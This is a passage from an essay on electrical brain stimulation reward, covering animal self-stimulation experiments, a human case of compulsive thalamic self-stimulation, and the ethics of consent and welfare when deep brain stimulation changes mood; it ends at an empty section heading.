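Green and Rachlin (1991), in *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*, tested whether one reward can substitute for another. They gave rats two levers and varied how many presses each required. Rats shifted most readily to the lever requiring fewer presses when both delivered brain stimulation, and least readily when one gave food and the other water, which makes sense because food doesn't relieve thirst. Shizgal reads the results as showing that rats will trade food or water for stimulation as readily as they trade food for food or water for water. If so, stimulation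 competes with other rewards as an ordinary reward would, even though it supplies neither nutrients nor water.

Shizgal and his colleagues have turned this idea into a model of how strength and cost together determine the time a rat spends pressing. In simplified form, the payoff from pressing is:

payoff = reward intensity × probability of reward ÷ cost

Here cost is the time for which the rat must hold down the lever to earn a burst of current. Reward intensity rises with the number of nerve impulses that the current triggers, but it levels off, so beyond a certain point a stronger current is no more rewarding. The rat then weighs the payoff against everything else it could do in the box, such as grooming, exploring or resting:

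share of time spent pressing = P^a ÷ (P^a + E^a)

P is the payoff from pressing, E is the payoff from everything else, and a sets how sharply the rat switches between them. If a is 2 and P is twice E, the rat will spend 80% of its time pressing. If the rat must then do four times as much work for the same current, P drops to half of E and the share falls to 20%. But if E then falls to a quarter of its value, the share returns to 80%, even though this time the current and the work needed to get it stayed the same.

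On this model, an animal may press nearly all the time because the reward is very strong, because it takes very little work to get, or because the box offers very little else to do. Press counts aren't enough to distinguish these explanations if the work required stays the same. They can also mislead researchers about how drugs act. Cocaine makes rats work harder for current, and researchers long assumed that it did so by making the reward circuit more sensitive. When Hernandez and colleagues varied both the strength of the stimulation and the work required, they found that most of the effect had a different cause. Cocaine may have made the work seem easier.

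Shizgal's *On the neural computation of utility* (1999) lists nicotine, heroin, cannabis and amphetamine among the other drugs that strengthen the rewarding effect of the current. A rat on one of them may give up or endure more for the current than it otherwise would, so the same electrode and settings can produce quite different behaviour.

### Mice that kept pressing despite shocks

The best evidence that stimulation alone can produce something like compulsion comes from mice. Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues at the University of Geneva used light to activate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015), they report that all the mice readily learned to press a lever for the light. When the experimenters added a mild foot shock, some mice stopped pressing and others carried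 on.

In a second paper, *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018), roughly 60% of the mice kept pressing despite the shocks. The researchers traced the difference to a connection between the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps weigh outcomes, and the dorsal striatum, which helps select actions. This connection remained stronger in the mice that persisted. Artificially strengthening it in mice that had given up made them press despite the shocks, and weakening it in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

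The experimenters showed that the connection drives the behaviour, rather than just accompanying it, by both strengthening and weakening the connection. "Stochastic" in the title refers to chance. The mice split into two groups even though they were genetically very similar and had the same opportunity to stimulate themselves, so neither their genes nor their access to the light is an obvious explanation.

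There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to people with electrodes. First, the shock was mild, and a mouse that tolerates it may only value the light more than other mice do. The strengthened connection makes that less likely to be the full explanation, but doesn't rule it out. Second, light excites dopamine neurons directly, and Shizgal suggests that the brain would be much less able to cancel the resulting burst than one that an electrode causes indirectly. Mice that activate these neurons with light may therefore be more prone to runaway learning than patients with DBS.

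### Portenoy's patient

The clearest human case is a 48-year-old woman in the 1980s. Surgeons had placed an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues examined her after she had begun to use the stimulator compulsively, and reported the case in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986). Berridge later interpreted her behaviour as wanting without much liking.

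Soon after the operation she noticed that the current caused erotic sensations as well as affecting her pain. She got the most pleasure from running the stimulator continuously at 75% of its maximum amplitude and adding short bursts at full strength. The bursts aroused her but did not bring her to orgasm. She kept using the stimulator even though she had several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat and developed neurological and behavioural symptoms at the highest settings.

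At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. A chronic sore formed on the fingertip she used to turn the amplitude dial. She often tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

Retellings tend to stress the pleasure, as the title of Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* does, but the passage it quotes from the paper is mostly about harm. Over the last two years that the passage covers, the woman's compulsive self-stimulation came with frequent attacks of anxiety and a feeling of being detached from herself. She also had periods of drinking large amounts of water without physical need, and became almost completely inactive.

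Portenoy and colleagues found that while the current was on, the left side of the patient's body became weak and lost sensation. Her verbal abilities got worse, but she became better at judging shapes and spatial relations. Her level of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose. Brain scans showed that glucose use increased on both sides of her brain, although the electrode was on only one side. Before stimulation, glucose use had been low in the right hemisphere.

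Her case meets the human definition of compulsion better than B-19's, because she tried to stop. She also accepted serious harm, some of which the current caused. The researchers concluded that DBS could cause addiction. One patient is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often it does or what made her vulnerable.

Her motives are hard to separate. She had the stimulator for pain, so she may at first have turned it up for relief as well as for the erotic sensations. If her anxiety came on when the current was off, she may have been physically dependent too. Her electrode was in a part of the thalamus that handles bodily sensation, outside the usual map of the reward circuit, so surgeons can't prevent every such case just by avoiding the accumbens or the septal area.

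### Gambling and overuse on dopamine drugs

Far more people have developed compulsions from drugs for Parkinson's disease than from electrodes. Doctors treat the loss of dopamine with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients who have never had a gambling problem then lose their savings in casinos. Others can't stop shopping, eating or seeking sex.

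Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. They found that 13.6% had at least one of these four problems:

| Problem | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 5.7% |
| Problem or pathological gambling | 5.0% |
| Binge eating | 4.3% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 3.5% |

The rate was 17.1% among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% among the rest. These figures count only people who had a problem around the time of the survey, so the share who develop one at some point is higher. Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed about 400 French patients and estimated that within five years roughly half of those who had taken an agonist would have such a problem, compared with 12% of those who had never taken one. They used a broader definition, which accounts for some of the difference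 between the studies.

Doctors tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients, who may be more prone to gamble anyway, so a simple comparison could exaggerate the drugs' effect. But the behaviour usually eases when doctors reduce or stop the agonist, and it can also appear in people who don't have Parkinson's disease and take the same drugs for restless legs. Both facts are hard to explain unless the drugs are responsible.

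A smaller group of patients overuse the medicine itself. They take much more levodopa than they need for movement, hoard pills and ask several doctors for prescriptions, even when the extra doses cause violent involuntary movements. Neurologists call this dopamine dysregulation syndrome and have found it in about 3 or 4% of patients at specialist clinics. It mostly involves drugs whose effect patients can feel soon after a dose, such as levodopa and injected apomorphine.

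Portenoy's patient worked the dial that gave her the sensation, whereas the gamblers usually take their dopamine agonist as prescribed and crave gambling. A steady change in the dopamine system can make a person compulsive about an activity that has no direct connection with the treatment. A clinician who looks only for overuse of a drug or device will miss this, and taking the controls away from the patient won't prevent it.

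### How rare compulsion is among DBS patients

Well over 100,000 people have received DBS, and doctors have published only a handful of cases of compulsive self-stimulation. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 case of a man with an electrode in the right subthalamic nucleus for Parkinson's disease. He discovered that switching the stimulator on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, and he became fond of it. His problem was milder than the one Portenoy described, and his enjoyment of the sensation does not amount to a compulsion.

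Doctors don't publish every case, and patients may be too embarrassed to report theirs. But even if a hundred cases went unreported for every one published, the rate would still be under 1%. Compulsive gambling or shopping is a more realistic concern. After surgery on the subthalamic nucleus, patients usually need less dopamine medication and many lose these urges, although a few develop them for the first time.

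The low rate of compulsive self-stimulation applies to DBS as doctors now practise it, with continuous current and a limit on how far the patient can turn it up. We should not expect the same rate from a device that gave its user a burst of pleasure at the press of a button.

How quickly a reward arrives seems to affect whether it overrides other needs. Rossi and Stutz's rats got current within moments of pressing, while the harm from missing a meal built up over hours. Patients who overuse Parkinson's medication also favour fast-acting drugs. The evidence is indirect, because these immediate rewards were also strong.

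The evidence better supports the explanation that compulsion depends on the user controlling the stimulation. Rats neglected food when they worked for the current, but ate normally when experimenters delivered it in the same pattern. Continuous DBS likewise gives the patient no particular action to repeat. This protection is limited, however, because patients on dopamine agonists became compulsive about gambling, which was not part of their treatment.

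The clearest evidence that alternatives matter comes from rats. With the same kind of electrode, they starved themselves when food was available only briefly, but used the stimulation heavily and sustainably when food was always there. Similarly, most rats give up cocaine when they can have sweetened water instead, even after long use, and only a small minority keep choosing the drug. Portenoy's patient did have alternatives, including a family, but a person in chronic pain may get less from them than a healthy person would.

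It is less clear that users keep increasing the stimulation if nothing sets an upper limit. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers that both delivered current. Each press made the current slightly stronger on one lever and slightly weaker on the other. Over sessions of four and six hours, the rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. Portenoy's patient had a dial with a maximum and tampered with the device to get past it.

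## Consent: when the treatment changes the person who judges it

Portenoy's patient sometimes begged people to limit her access to the stimulator and soon afterwards demanded it back. A doctor who wanted to respect her wishes would have had to choose which request to follow. The usual rules on consent give little help because they are based on the assumption that a treatment acts on the illness and leaves the patient's judgment alone. Brain stimulation can change mood, preferences and tolerance of risk, so a patient may judge the treatment differently when the current is on.

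### What valid consent requires

Most ethicists accept at least three conditions for valid consent, set out in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017). The doctor must give the patient the information needed for the decision, in terms the patient can follow. The patient must have the capacity to understand that information and use it to decide. The decision must also be voluntary, meaning free of coercion and manipulation.

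*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes the capacity test used in England and Wales, where the law presumes that people over 16 have capacity. If someone challenges that presumption, an assessor checks whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Someone who can't do all four lacks legal capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain is the cause. The test covers one decision at a time, so a person may have the capacity to agree to a blood test but not to choose between two operations. It doesn't require the decision to be wise or to fit the person's earlier values.

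Depressed patients usually pass tests of their capacity to consent. Beeker and colleagues cite a study in which 5.4% of depressed inpatients had impaired understanding and 7.6% had impaired reasoning. *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* likewise reports uncompromised capacity in patients who had enrolled in DBS trials for depression. False hope seems to be a more common problem. Candidates for these trials tend to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks, partly because they don't fully distinguish research from ordinary care. Their optimism is understandable, since patients in one of the largest studies had been in their current episode of depression for an average of 10.8 years.

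A patient who understands the facts may still be unable to give valid consent. Doctors told a 49-year-old woman that electroconvulsive therapy carried a 1 in 3,000 risk of death, and she replied that she hoped to be the one who died. Beeker and colleagues consider her incompetent to consent, because she was using consent to seek the kind of harm it exists to prevent.

### How Tulane recruited its patients

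Robert Heath's programme at Tulane had trouble meeting the ordinary requirements for consent even before stimulation began. Baumeister counts about 100 patients over three decades from 1950 in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (2000). Heath's team first treated schizophrenia and later other conditions. According to Scientific American, most of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals.

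Many of these patients were severely ill, so their capacity to consent was open to doubt. Heath also couldn't have told the first patients much about the risks, because hardly anyone had put electrodes deep in a human brain before.

The main doubt about B-19, the man whose sexuality Heath tried to change, is whether he consented freely. He was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Even if nobody promised him leniency, a man in custody may fear that refusing will count against him. Psychiatrists at the time also classified homosexuality as a disorder, which made the experiment look like treatment.

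Baumeister writes that accounts of the Tulane work were nearly all admiring for almost twenty years, and that sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. Writers still disagree about Heath. History News Network presents Lone Frank's 2018 book about him, *The Pleasure Shock*, as recovering the story of a forgotten pioneer whom colleagues admired and critics vilified. proto.life's *The shocking thing about the brain* (2018) also calls him a pioneer, but adds that he often crossed ethical lines.

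Part of the disagreement is about which standards to apply. AANS Neurosurgeon's *In Review*, which discusses the same book, points out that the first drugs for mood and behaviour were still several years away when Heath began. Egas Moniz had just won a Nobel Prize for treating schizophrenia with lobotomy, and an electrode that a doctor could switch off looked mild by comparison. But the Nuremberg Code had made voluntary consent a condition of human experiments in 1947. The comparison with lobotomy also doesn't justify the 1970 experiment on B-19, because psychiatric drugs were in wide use by then.

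American courts and legislators tightened the rules soon afterwards. The Wayne County Circuit Court's *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973) concerned a man known as John Doe, whom the state had confined since 1955. Researchers in Detroit planned to place electrodes in his brain for a study of surgery to control aggression. Doe had signed a consent form, his parents had agreed, and two review committees had approved the plan.

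The court nevertheless held that a patient detained against his will cannot give informed consent to experimental brain surgery of this kind, which it considered dangerous, irreversible and of uncertain benefit. It accepted that such patients can consent to ordinary operations. Doe had a reason to please his doctors that no consent form could remove, because their opinion might affect whether the state ever released him. The ruling came from a trial court and didn't bind courts elsewhere, but in 1974 Congress required ethics committee review for much federally funded research on people.

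DBS researchers now work under the Declaration of Helsinki, the international standards of good clinical practice and, in the Netherlands, a statute on medical research, according to Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*. They regard DBS for psychiatric conditions other than obsessive-compulsive disorder as experimental, and so think doctors should offer it only within research. They add that researchers should make sure the wish to take part comes from the patient and not from a partner or relative. They worry that doctors avoid these protections by treating patients first and publishing the results as small case series.

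All these rules concern the decision to start treatment. Even if a patient meets every one of them, the treatment can change how the patient judges it once it begins.

### A happy patient with the same symptoms

Damiaan Denys, a psychiatrist who pioneered DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder, told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman whose compulsions had not eased after the operation. At one combination of settings she suddenly felt very happy, and she asked him to leave the device as it was because she finally felt well. Denys answered that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched it off. He thought it would be dangerous for psychiatry to start offering happiness.

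Denys's reason concerns the purpose of medicine and would apply even if the woman's judgment were perfect. The medical ethicist Maartje Schermer finds it only partly convincing. Doctors already prescribe beta blockers for stage fright and perform cosmetic surgery, and some definitions of health are broad enough to include happiness. She still thinks stopping was probably justified, partly because she doubts that the happiness improved the woman's life, but that doubt is about welfare rather than consent.

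Nothing in Denys's account suggests that the woman failed to understand her situation, and she would probably have passed English law's test of mental capacity. If something was wrong with her request, it must have been where her preference came from.

### A choice between mania and disability

Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a harder case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Their patient had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus for advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after the operation, aged 62, he entered hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. A mood stabiliser did not relieve the mania. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, had run up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions.

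When the doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood and insight returned to normal, but his movement became so poor that he could not leave his bed. No intermediate setting kept him both mentally well and able to move. He could live either in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage daily tasks.

After a thorough ethical evaluation, the doctors asked him to decide while he was not being stimulated, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose stimulation and, in accordance with his wishes, was legally committed to a chronic ward at the regional psychiatric hospital.

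Because the doctors asked him with the stimulation off, they could be sure that his choice was not a product of the mania. He had also lived in both states, so he knew more about the alternatives than most patients do. Still, his unstimulated state was not necessarily neutral, because a man who cannot get out of bed will be strongly inclined to accept almost anything that lets him move. But the treatment offered a way out of that condition, so his wish to escape it hardly counts as a distortion.

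His choice was also less final than it sounds, because his doctors could turn the stimulation down later and ask him again. He would, however, be bedridden again while he answered.

Philosophers disagree about what the man's decision shows. Felicitas Kraemer has argued that a patient's decision of this kind had more to do with feeling authentic than with autonomy, while Walter Glannon discusses it as a matter of autonomy. Richter (2026) contrasts the two views in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* and finds such readings somewhat speculative, because Kraemer's conclusions rest on one patient's testimony.

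### Whether a request made under stimulation counts

Denys might have defended his decision by saying that the woman's request had no authority because the current produced it. Set out in full, that argument would be:

1. A patient's request has authority only if it comes from the patient's own values and judgment.
2. The current has changed the values or judgment behind this request.
3. Values or judgment that a current has changed are not the patient's own.
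4. Therefore the request has no authority.

The first premise sets a stricter standard than the law. Beeker and colleagues also think it is risky in practice, because doctors can only check whether a choice is authentic after the patient has made it, and they may be tempted to call choices they dislike inauthentic. Severe illness can change a person's goals within weeks, even without an electrode, and Beeker and colleagues see no workable way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. But if we drop the premise completely, we have no objection to a device that rewrites someone's values, as long as the person can still pass a test of reasoning.

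Premise 2 is a factual claim, and the request alone is weak evidence for it. Someone whose migraine lifts after taking a pill will ask for it again, and few people would conclude that the pill has corrupted their judgment. The woman had felt bad and now felt well, which is an ordinary reason to want more of the treatment.

Stimulation can affect judgment, though. Meier and D'Sa cite evidence that it changes some Parkinson's patients' aversion to risk. They also imagine a patient, Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's and learns that she has bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she turns down a major operation that might prolong her life. With it off, she feels able to cope and is more confident about having the operation. She passes the test of capacity both times, so her surgeons can't use it to choose between her answers.

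The argument depends most on the third premise, which would rule out far too much. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* notes that the aim of psychiatric DBS may be to change values, beliefs or emotional reactions that belong to the disorder. If every such change made a preference foreign, a patient freed from suicidal despair by DBS could never validly ask to continue it. The premise also leaves out how the illness has already changed the person's preferences. Some patients regard their symptoms as an intrusion and others as part of who they are, so we can't assume that the untreated state is the authentic one.

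### Approving of the change afterwards

DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, rejects the idea behind premise 3. He distinguishes two meanings of identity. Numerical identity is being the same individual over time, and a person who remembers life before the treatment clearly still has it. Narrative identity is a person's conception of themselves, including their central values, relationships and life story.

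A treatment that changes someone's personality alters their narrative identity. DeGrazia argues that people who fear it will create "a new person" often confuse this change with a loss of numerical identity, which would amount to death. He also doubts that anyone has a fixed "true self" independent of how they understand and direct their own life. If people autonomously choose to become more confident with the help of an antidepressant, he sees nothing inauthentic in the result. Some patients on Prozac have said they felt fully themselves only while taking it.

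*Autonomy and Authenticity of Enhanced Personality Traits* (Bublitz and Merkel, 2009) goes further and argues that we shouldn't require people to be authentic before we count them as autonomous. It also denies that new ways of enhancing personality endanger autonomy in any special way.

Schermer uses both works to judge the case of the happy patient. She holds that a change is the person's own if the person knows how it came about, was not forced or secretly manipulated into it, and approves of it afterward. Approval beforehand, or with the device both on and off, would be reassuring but is not necessary. If the woman's reasoning was intact and she met these conditions, her request was autonomous.

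This stretches DeGrazia's argument somewhat, because the people in his examples decide in advance that they want to change, while Denys's patient agreed to treatment for her compulsions and became happy by accident. On a rival view, defended in a book Merkel co-wrote, a change of personality is authentic only if the patient approved of it beforehand. That way, the stimulation can't have influenced the approval. But under this rule, patients could never validly accept an unexpected change of personality, however welcome. They would also have to judge a state they may never have experienced, and someone who has been depressed since childhood may have little idea what they are agreeing to.

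A more serious weakness in Schermer's view is that a strong enough stimulus could itself make the patient approve of it. Suppose one device removes a patient's compulsions, while another leaves a second patient's compulsions in place but makes the patient content with everything, including the device. Both patients will say they are glad to have it. We can't tell from their approval which device each one has, and people's approval would be just as ambiguous as a score for a learning system.

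The requirement that patients understand the origin of the change gives some protection, since a manic patient who has lost insight would not meet it. But a patient may know that an electrode has raised her mood and still be unable to tell how much it has also improved her opinion of the treatment. Meier and D'Sa point out that patients often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because the two merge into one apparently coherent story.

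Richter discusses a similar difficulty with brainwashing. A good person brainwashed into doing wrong still acts on beliefs and desires and can plan how to satisfy those desires, but we would not ordinarily hold them morally responsible.

Knowing what caused a change can also make it harder to approve of. Leuenberger (2021), in *Losing Meaning*, argues that when people attribute a feeling or trait to biochemistry, they may stop seeing it as a meaningful part of themselves. Her example is Sam, whose interest in pornography disappeared when he took Prozac for depression. He had defended that side of himself for years, and now it seemed to him a symptom of illness. He experienced this as a loss. How quickly a change happens and how visible its cause is both influence whether people think this way, and DBS can act within minutes of someone adjusting a setting. A patient who disowns a mood induced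 by DBS may therefore be reacting as much to knowing its cause as to the mood itself.

A person's approval of a treatment that has changed them is still useful evidence. It should count for less the more directly the treatment acts on mood, and for more if it persists when the stimulation is off.

### Asking in both states

Unlike brain surgery, stimulation is largely reversible, so doctors can often ask the same question with and without it. Meier and D'Sa propose doing this whenever a patient with a stimulator faces a treatment decision. If a patient lacks capacity in one state, the doctors should try the other. If the patient has capacity in both and gives the same answer, they need not look further. For patients whose answers differ, Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to proceed:

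| Way to proceed | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice made in the patient's usual state | It fits the preferences the patient has most of the time | The settings may have to change later |
| Follow the latest choice | The patient has had the most time and information | The patient may be in an unusual state at the last consultation |
| Follow the earliest choice | The patient will often have made it in the usual state | The patient has had the least time and information |
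| Show the patient the reasons they gave in the other state, then ask again | The patient can compare both lines of reasoning | It takes a lot of time, and no state is neutral |
| Change the options until the patient chooses the same one in both states | It removes the conflict | The patient may have little real choice left |

Meier and D'Sa don't recommend any one of these over the others, because the choice depends on disputed theories of the self. They think the fourth would give the most detailed picture, but the patient always reads the recorded reasons either with stimulation or without it. A clinician could try to judge which answer better fits the patient's life story, but few know their patients well enough.

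These methods suit decisions about a separate treatment, such as Ruth's operation, but work less well for decisions about the stimulation itself. The rule of following the patient's usual state, for example, would favour whatever setting the patient already had. Switching off the stimulation can also be dangerous for psychiatric patients, who may become extremely distressed or a risk to themselves. Even where it is safe, the effects of stimulation may take hours to fade, and a few changes in the brain may persist.

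A second conversation with the device off would still have helped Denys judge his patient's request. If she had asked for the setting again, he could not easily have dismissed this as an effect of the stimulation, although her memory of how good it felt might have influenced her. If she had no longer wanted it, he would have had better grounds for his decision than a general view about the purpose of medicine.

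Before surgery, patients could also use an advance directive to tell the team to ignore any later request to keep a setting that lifts mood without relieving symptoms. Meier and D'Sa explain that English law would not hold a patient to this, because people with capacity are free to change their minds. The directive would matter only if the patient had lost capacity, as the man with Parkinson's disease did during stimulation. His choice worked much like a directive, since he decided while competent what should happen when he was not. If Denys's patient had written a directive, she would have been free to revoke it as soon as she felt happy.

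### Refusing treatment and asking for more

A patient's right to refuse treatment is much stronger than any right to receive it. The Wayne County Circuit Court described an operation without informed consent as battery, a civil wrong, and a doctor's good intentions do not change that. But a patient's request for treatment does not oblige a doctor to provide it. Schermer relies on this difference in Denys's case, arguing that respect for autonomy protects patients from unwanted interference but does not require doctors to carry out their patients' wishes. On her view, Denys could decline even if the woman's request was fully autonomous.

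The woman may not have been demanding anything, however, since she asked Denys to leave her stimulator alone and he changed it. Leentjens and colleagues hold that a doctor should follow a competent patient's wishes even against medical advice, and they apply this to cases where DBS has not worked well enough. They also expect the doctor to check that the patient agrees to any adjustment. This matters more with DBS than with drugs, because patients can stop taking a pill on their own but depend on a doctor for most changes to the stimulator. Meier and D'Sa similarly write that clinicians can't insist on changing the settings of a patient who has capacity.

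If they are right, Denys did not have to make happiness a goal of treatment, but he could switch off the device only with the woman's agreement or for a strong medical reason, such as signs of hypomania. He may have had her agreement in a sense. The two of them were probably still looking for a setting that would relieve her compulsions, and her consent to the treatment covered that search. Her request to end the search at the setting that made her happy could then count as withdrawing part of that consent.

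If a current makes people want more of it, they will ask for more regardless of what they would otherwise have thought. A request to stop goes against this effect, so it is better evidence of the person's considered view. This is a reason to give more weight to the pleas for limits from Portenoy's patient than to her demands to have the stimulator back. But some refusals don't deserve this extra weight, because the current can cause them too. In Ruth's case, the current lowers her mood, so we would expect it to make her turn down the operation.

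## Welfare: whether an induced good mood makes a life better

A patient can give valid consent to something that leaves them worse off, so we also need to ask whether a mood raised by electrical stimulation is good for the patient. Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed that question in their 2012 article "How Happy Is Too Happy?". Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an excerpt from Lone Frank's book on Heath, retells the case behind that article.

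A 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalized anxiety had electrodes implanted in his nucleus accumbens, and the stimulation worked fairly well. When he went to a hospital in Tübingen a few years later for a new stimulator battery, Synofzik, a neurologist, tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate how he felt at each on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Amplitude | Happiness | Anxiety |
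|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | close to normal | close to normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts his ecstasy felt almost out of control. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which would also spare the $5,000 battery. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because he felt he needed to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their mood to rise and fall so that good events can feel good.

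The ratings cover only a short time at each setting, so they don't show how the man would have felt after a month at 4 volts. But the margin was narrow, since one extra volt raised his anxiety from nothing to 7.

Synofzik and his colleagues argued that doctors need not raise the voltage above a therapeutic setting just because a patient wants it, since patients don't decide how to calibrate a pacemaker either. The comparison is weak because a cardiologist can measure the heart's rhythm, while Synofzik had only the man's own ratings. If those ratings were good enough to rule out 2 and 5 volts, they should have been given some weight in the choice between 3 and 4.

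The three authors did not think it wrong in itself to make people happier with DBS, even healthy people. They objected on practical grounds, citing the lack of evidence that it benefits anyone, the risk of severe harm, and the cost. The device costs about $20,000, and the operation and hospital stay add $50,000 to $100,000, not counting battery changes. But this man already had the electrodes, so a higher setting meant no new brain surgery and little expense beyond more frequent battery changes. The case against it therefore depended mainly on whether the extra happiness would do him good or harm.

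### Removing suffering or restoring pleasure

Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered DBS for depression, would probably have refused him too. "It's not my job as a neurologist to make people happy," she told Frank. She wants to bring her patients from minus 10 to 0 and leave the rest to them.

In 2005 Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano published the first study of DBS for severe depression that no other treatment had relieved. They stimulated area 25, a small region of cortex near the base of the brain that seemed overactive in depressed people. Their first patient, a former nurse, noticed nothing at the lowest contact, even at 9 volts. At the next contact, half a millimetre higher, 6 volts gave her a sudden feeling of great calm. She compared it to seeing the first green shoots after a long winter. The feeling vanished when the current stopped.

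Other patients had similar reactions, and those who did had a good chance of improving over the following months. The lasting improvement came gradually and involved no euphoria. Mayberg compares it to taking one foot off the brake, which lets a car move but doesn't push it. One woman who had once had an alcohol problem went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel intoxicated. Mayberg told her there was nothing to wait for and that she would have to fill her life herself.

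Schlaepfer, a psychiatrist at the University of Bonn when Frank met him, has a different idea of depression. When he was a student, an old professor told him that depression has only one symptom, the inability to feel pleasure. He now thinks that this inability, called anhedonia, is central to depression and that psychological pain comes on top of it. He and the surgeon Volker Coenen stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, the tract whose stimulation made Olds's rats press the lever so fast. He argues that people need desire and enjoyment to work towards any goal.

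Mayberg thinks it naive to stimulate the reward system and predicts "people who demand more and more current". Schlaepfer replies that his team has never seen hypomania in patients stimulated at its target in the reward circuit, and says that the worst effect of too much current is like that of too much coffee. Each is defending a favoured stimulation target. Doctors have rarely reported compulsive self-stimulation, which counts against Mayberg's prediction, but Schlaepfer's evidence covers only his own team's patients and one part of the reward circuit.

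Schlaepfer and Mayberg disagree more about depression than about welfare. If Schlaepfer is right that anhedonia is the illness, then restoring pleasure brings a patient from minus 10 to 0, which Mayberg's rule permits. Neither theory of depression settles whether a man already at 0 would be better off at plus 3, which is roughly what Synofzik's patient wanted to find out.

### Four accounts of welfare

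Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a life go well for the person living it, and they give different answers about this man.

According to hedonism, only pleasure and the absence of pain matter. If the patient would have felt as good for weeks at 4 volts as he did during the test, a hedonist should say that Synofzik's refusal made his life worse. To a hedonist, it doesn't matter that the pleasure came from a battery. But hedonists count pleasure and pain over a whole life, so they also have to count the effects of the elation, such as a lost job or a broken marriage.

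On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The patient wanted to be happier and didn't get it, so on the simplest version he was worse off. Most defenders count only the desires that someone would have if fully informed, and his may not qualify because he had never lived at a higher setting for weeks. His request has some weight because he made it the next day, when he felt close to normal and was no longer under the influence of the 4-volt stimulation, although his memory of it may have tempted him.

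Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical examples are knowledge, friendship and achievement, and many lists also include pleasure. On this view, a higher setting would help the man if freedom from anxiety let him work and see his friends, and harm him if contentment made him neglect them, but his ratings don't measure either effect.

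In the philosopher Wayne Sumner's account of "authentic happiness", a person's life goes well if they find it satisfying and judge that it is going well, as long as they know the true conditions of their life and judge by their own values. A burst of elation is not enough. When the man said 4 volts was like being high, he was describing a feeling, not assessing his life. But he knew where the feeling came from, and if he had spent some weeks at a higher setting, considered his work, relationships and remaining symptoms, and concluded that his life was better, Sumner would have strong grounds for agreeing.

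Schermer applies Sumner's account to Denys's patient, who felt happy although her compulsions had not eased. Schermer doubts that a well-informed person would be satisfied with a good mood that left her as disabled as before, but accepts that being disabled and happy may be better than being disabled and miserable. Synofzik's patient is an easier case, because the stimulation had already relieved many of his symptoms.

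### The experience machine

Hedonism offers the most straightforward case for increasing the stimulation, but for decades most philosophers thought Robert Nozick had refuted it. In 1974 he imagined a machine that stimulates your brain to give you any experience you like. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. In his 1989 version, you enter for life and forget that you entered. Everyone else can enter too, so you don't need to stay out to help them. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

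Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, sets out the argument, which applies to any theory on which only experiences matter to welfare. In slightly simplified form:

1. If only experiences matter to welfare, most people who consider the machine will want to enter it.
2. Most people do not want to enter it.
3. Therefore it is false that only experiences matter to welfare.

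The conclusion follows, but premise 1 is doubtful because people don't choose only with their own welfare in mind. Hawkins would refuse the machine because inside it she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know this even if knowing were bad for her. Someone with that motive would refuse the machine even if hedonism were true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recommends a more modest version of the argument. Most people prefer reality to a more pleasant life in the machine, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for us in itself. This version doesn't require that everyone always choose what is best for them, but it fails if something else better explains why people refuse the machine.

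### Reversing the choice

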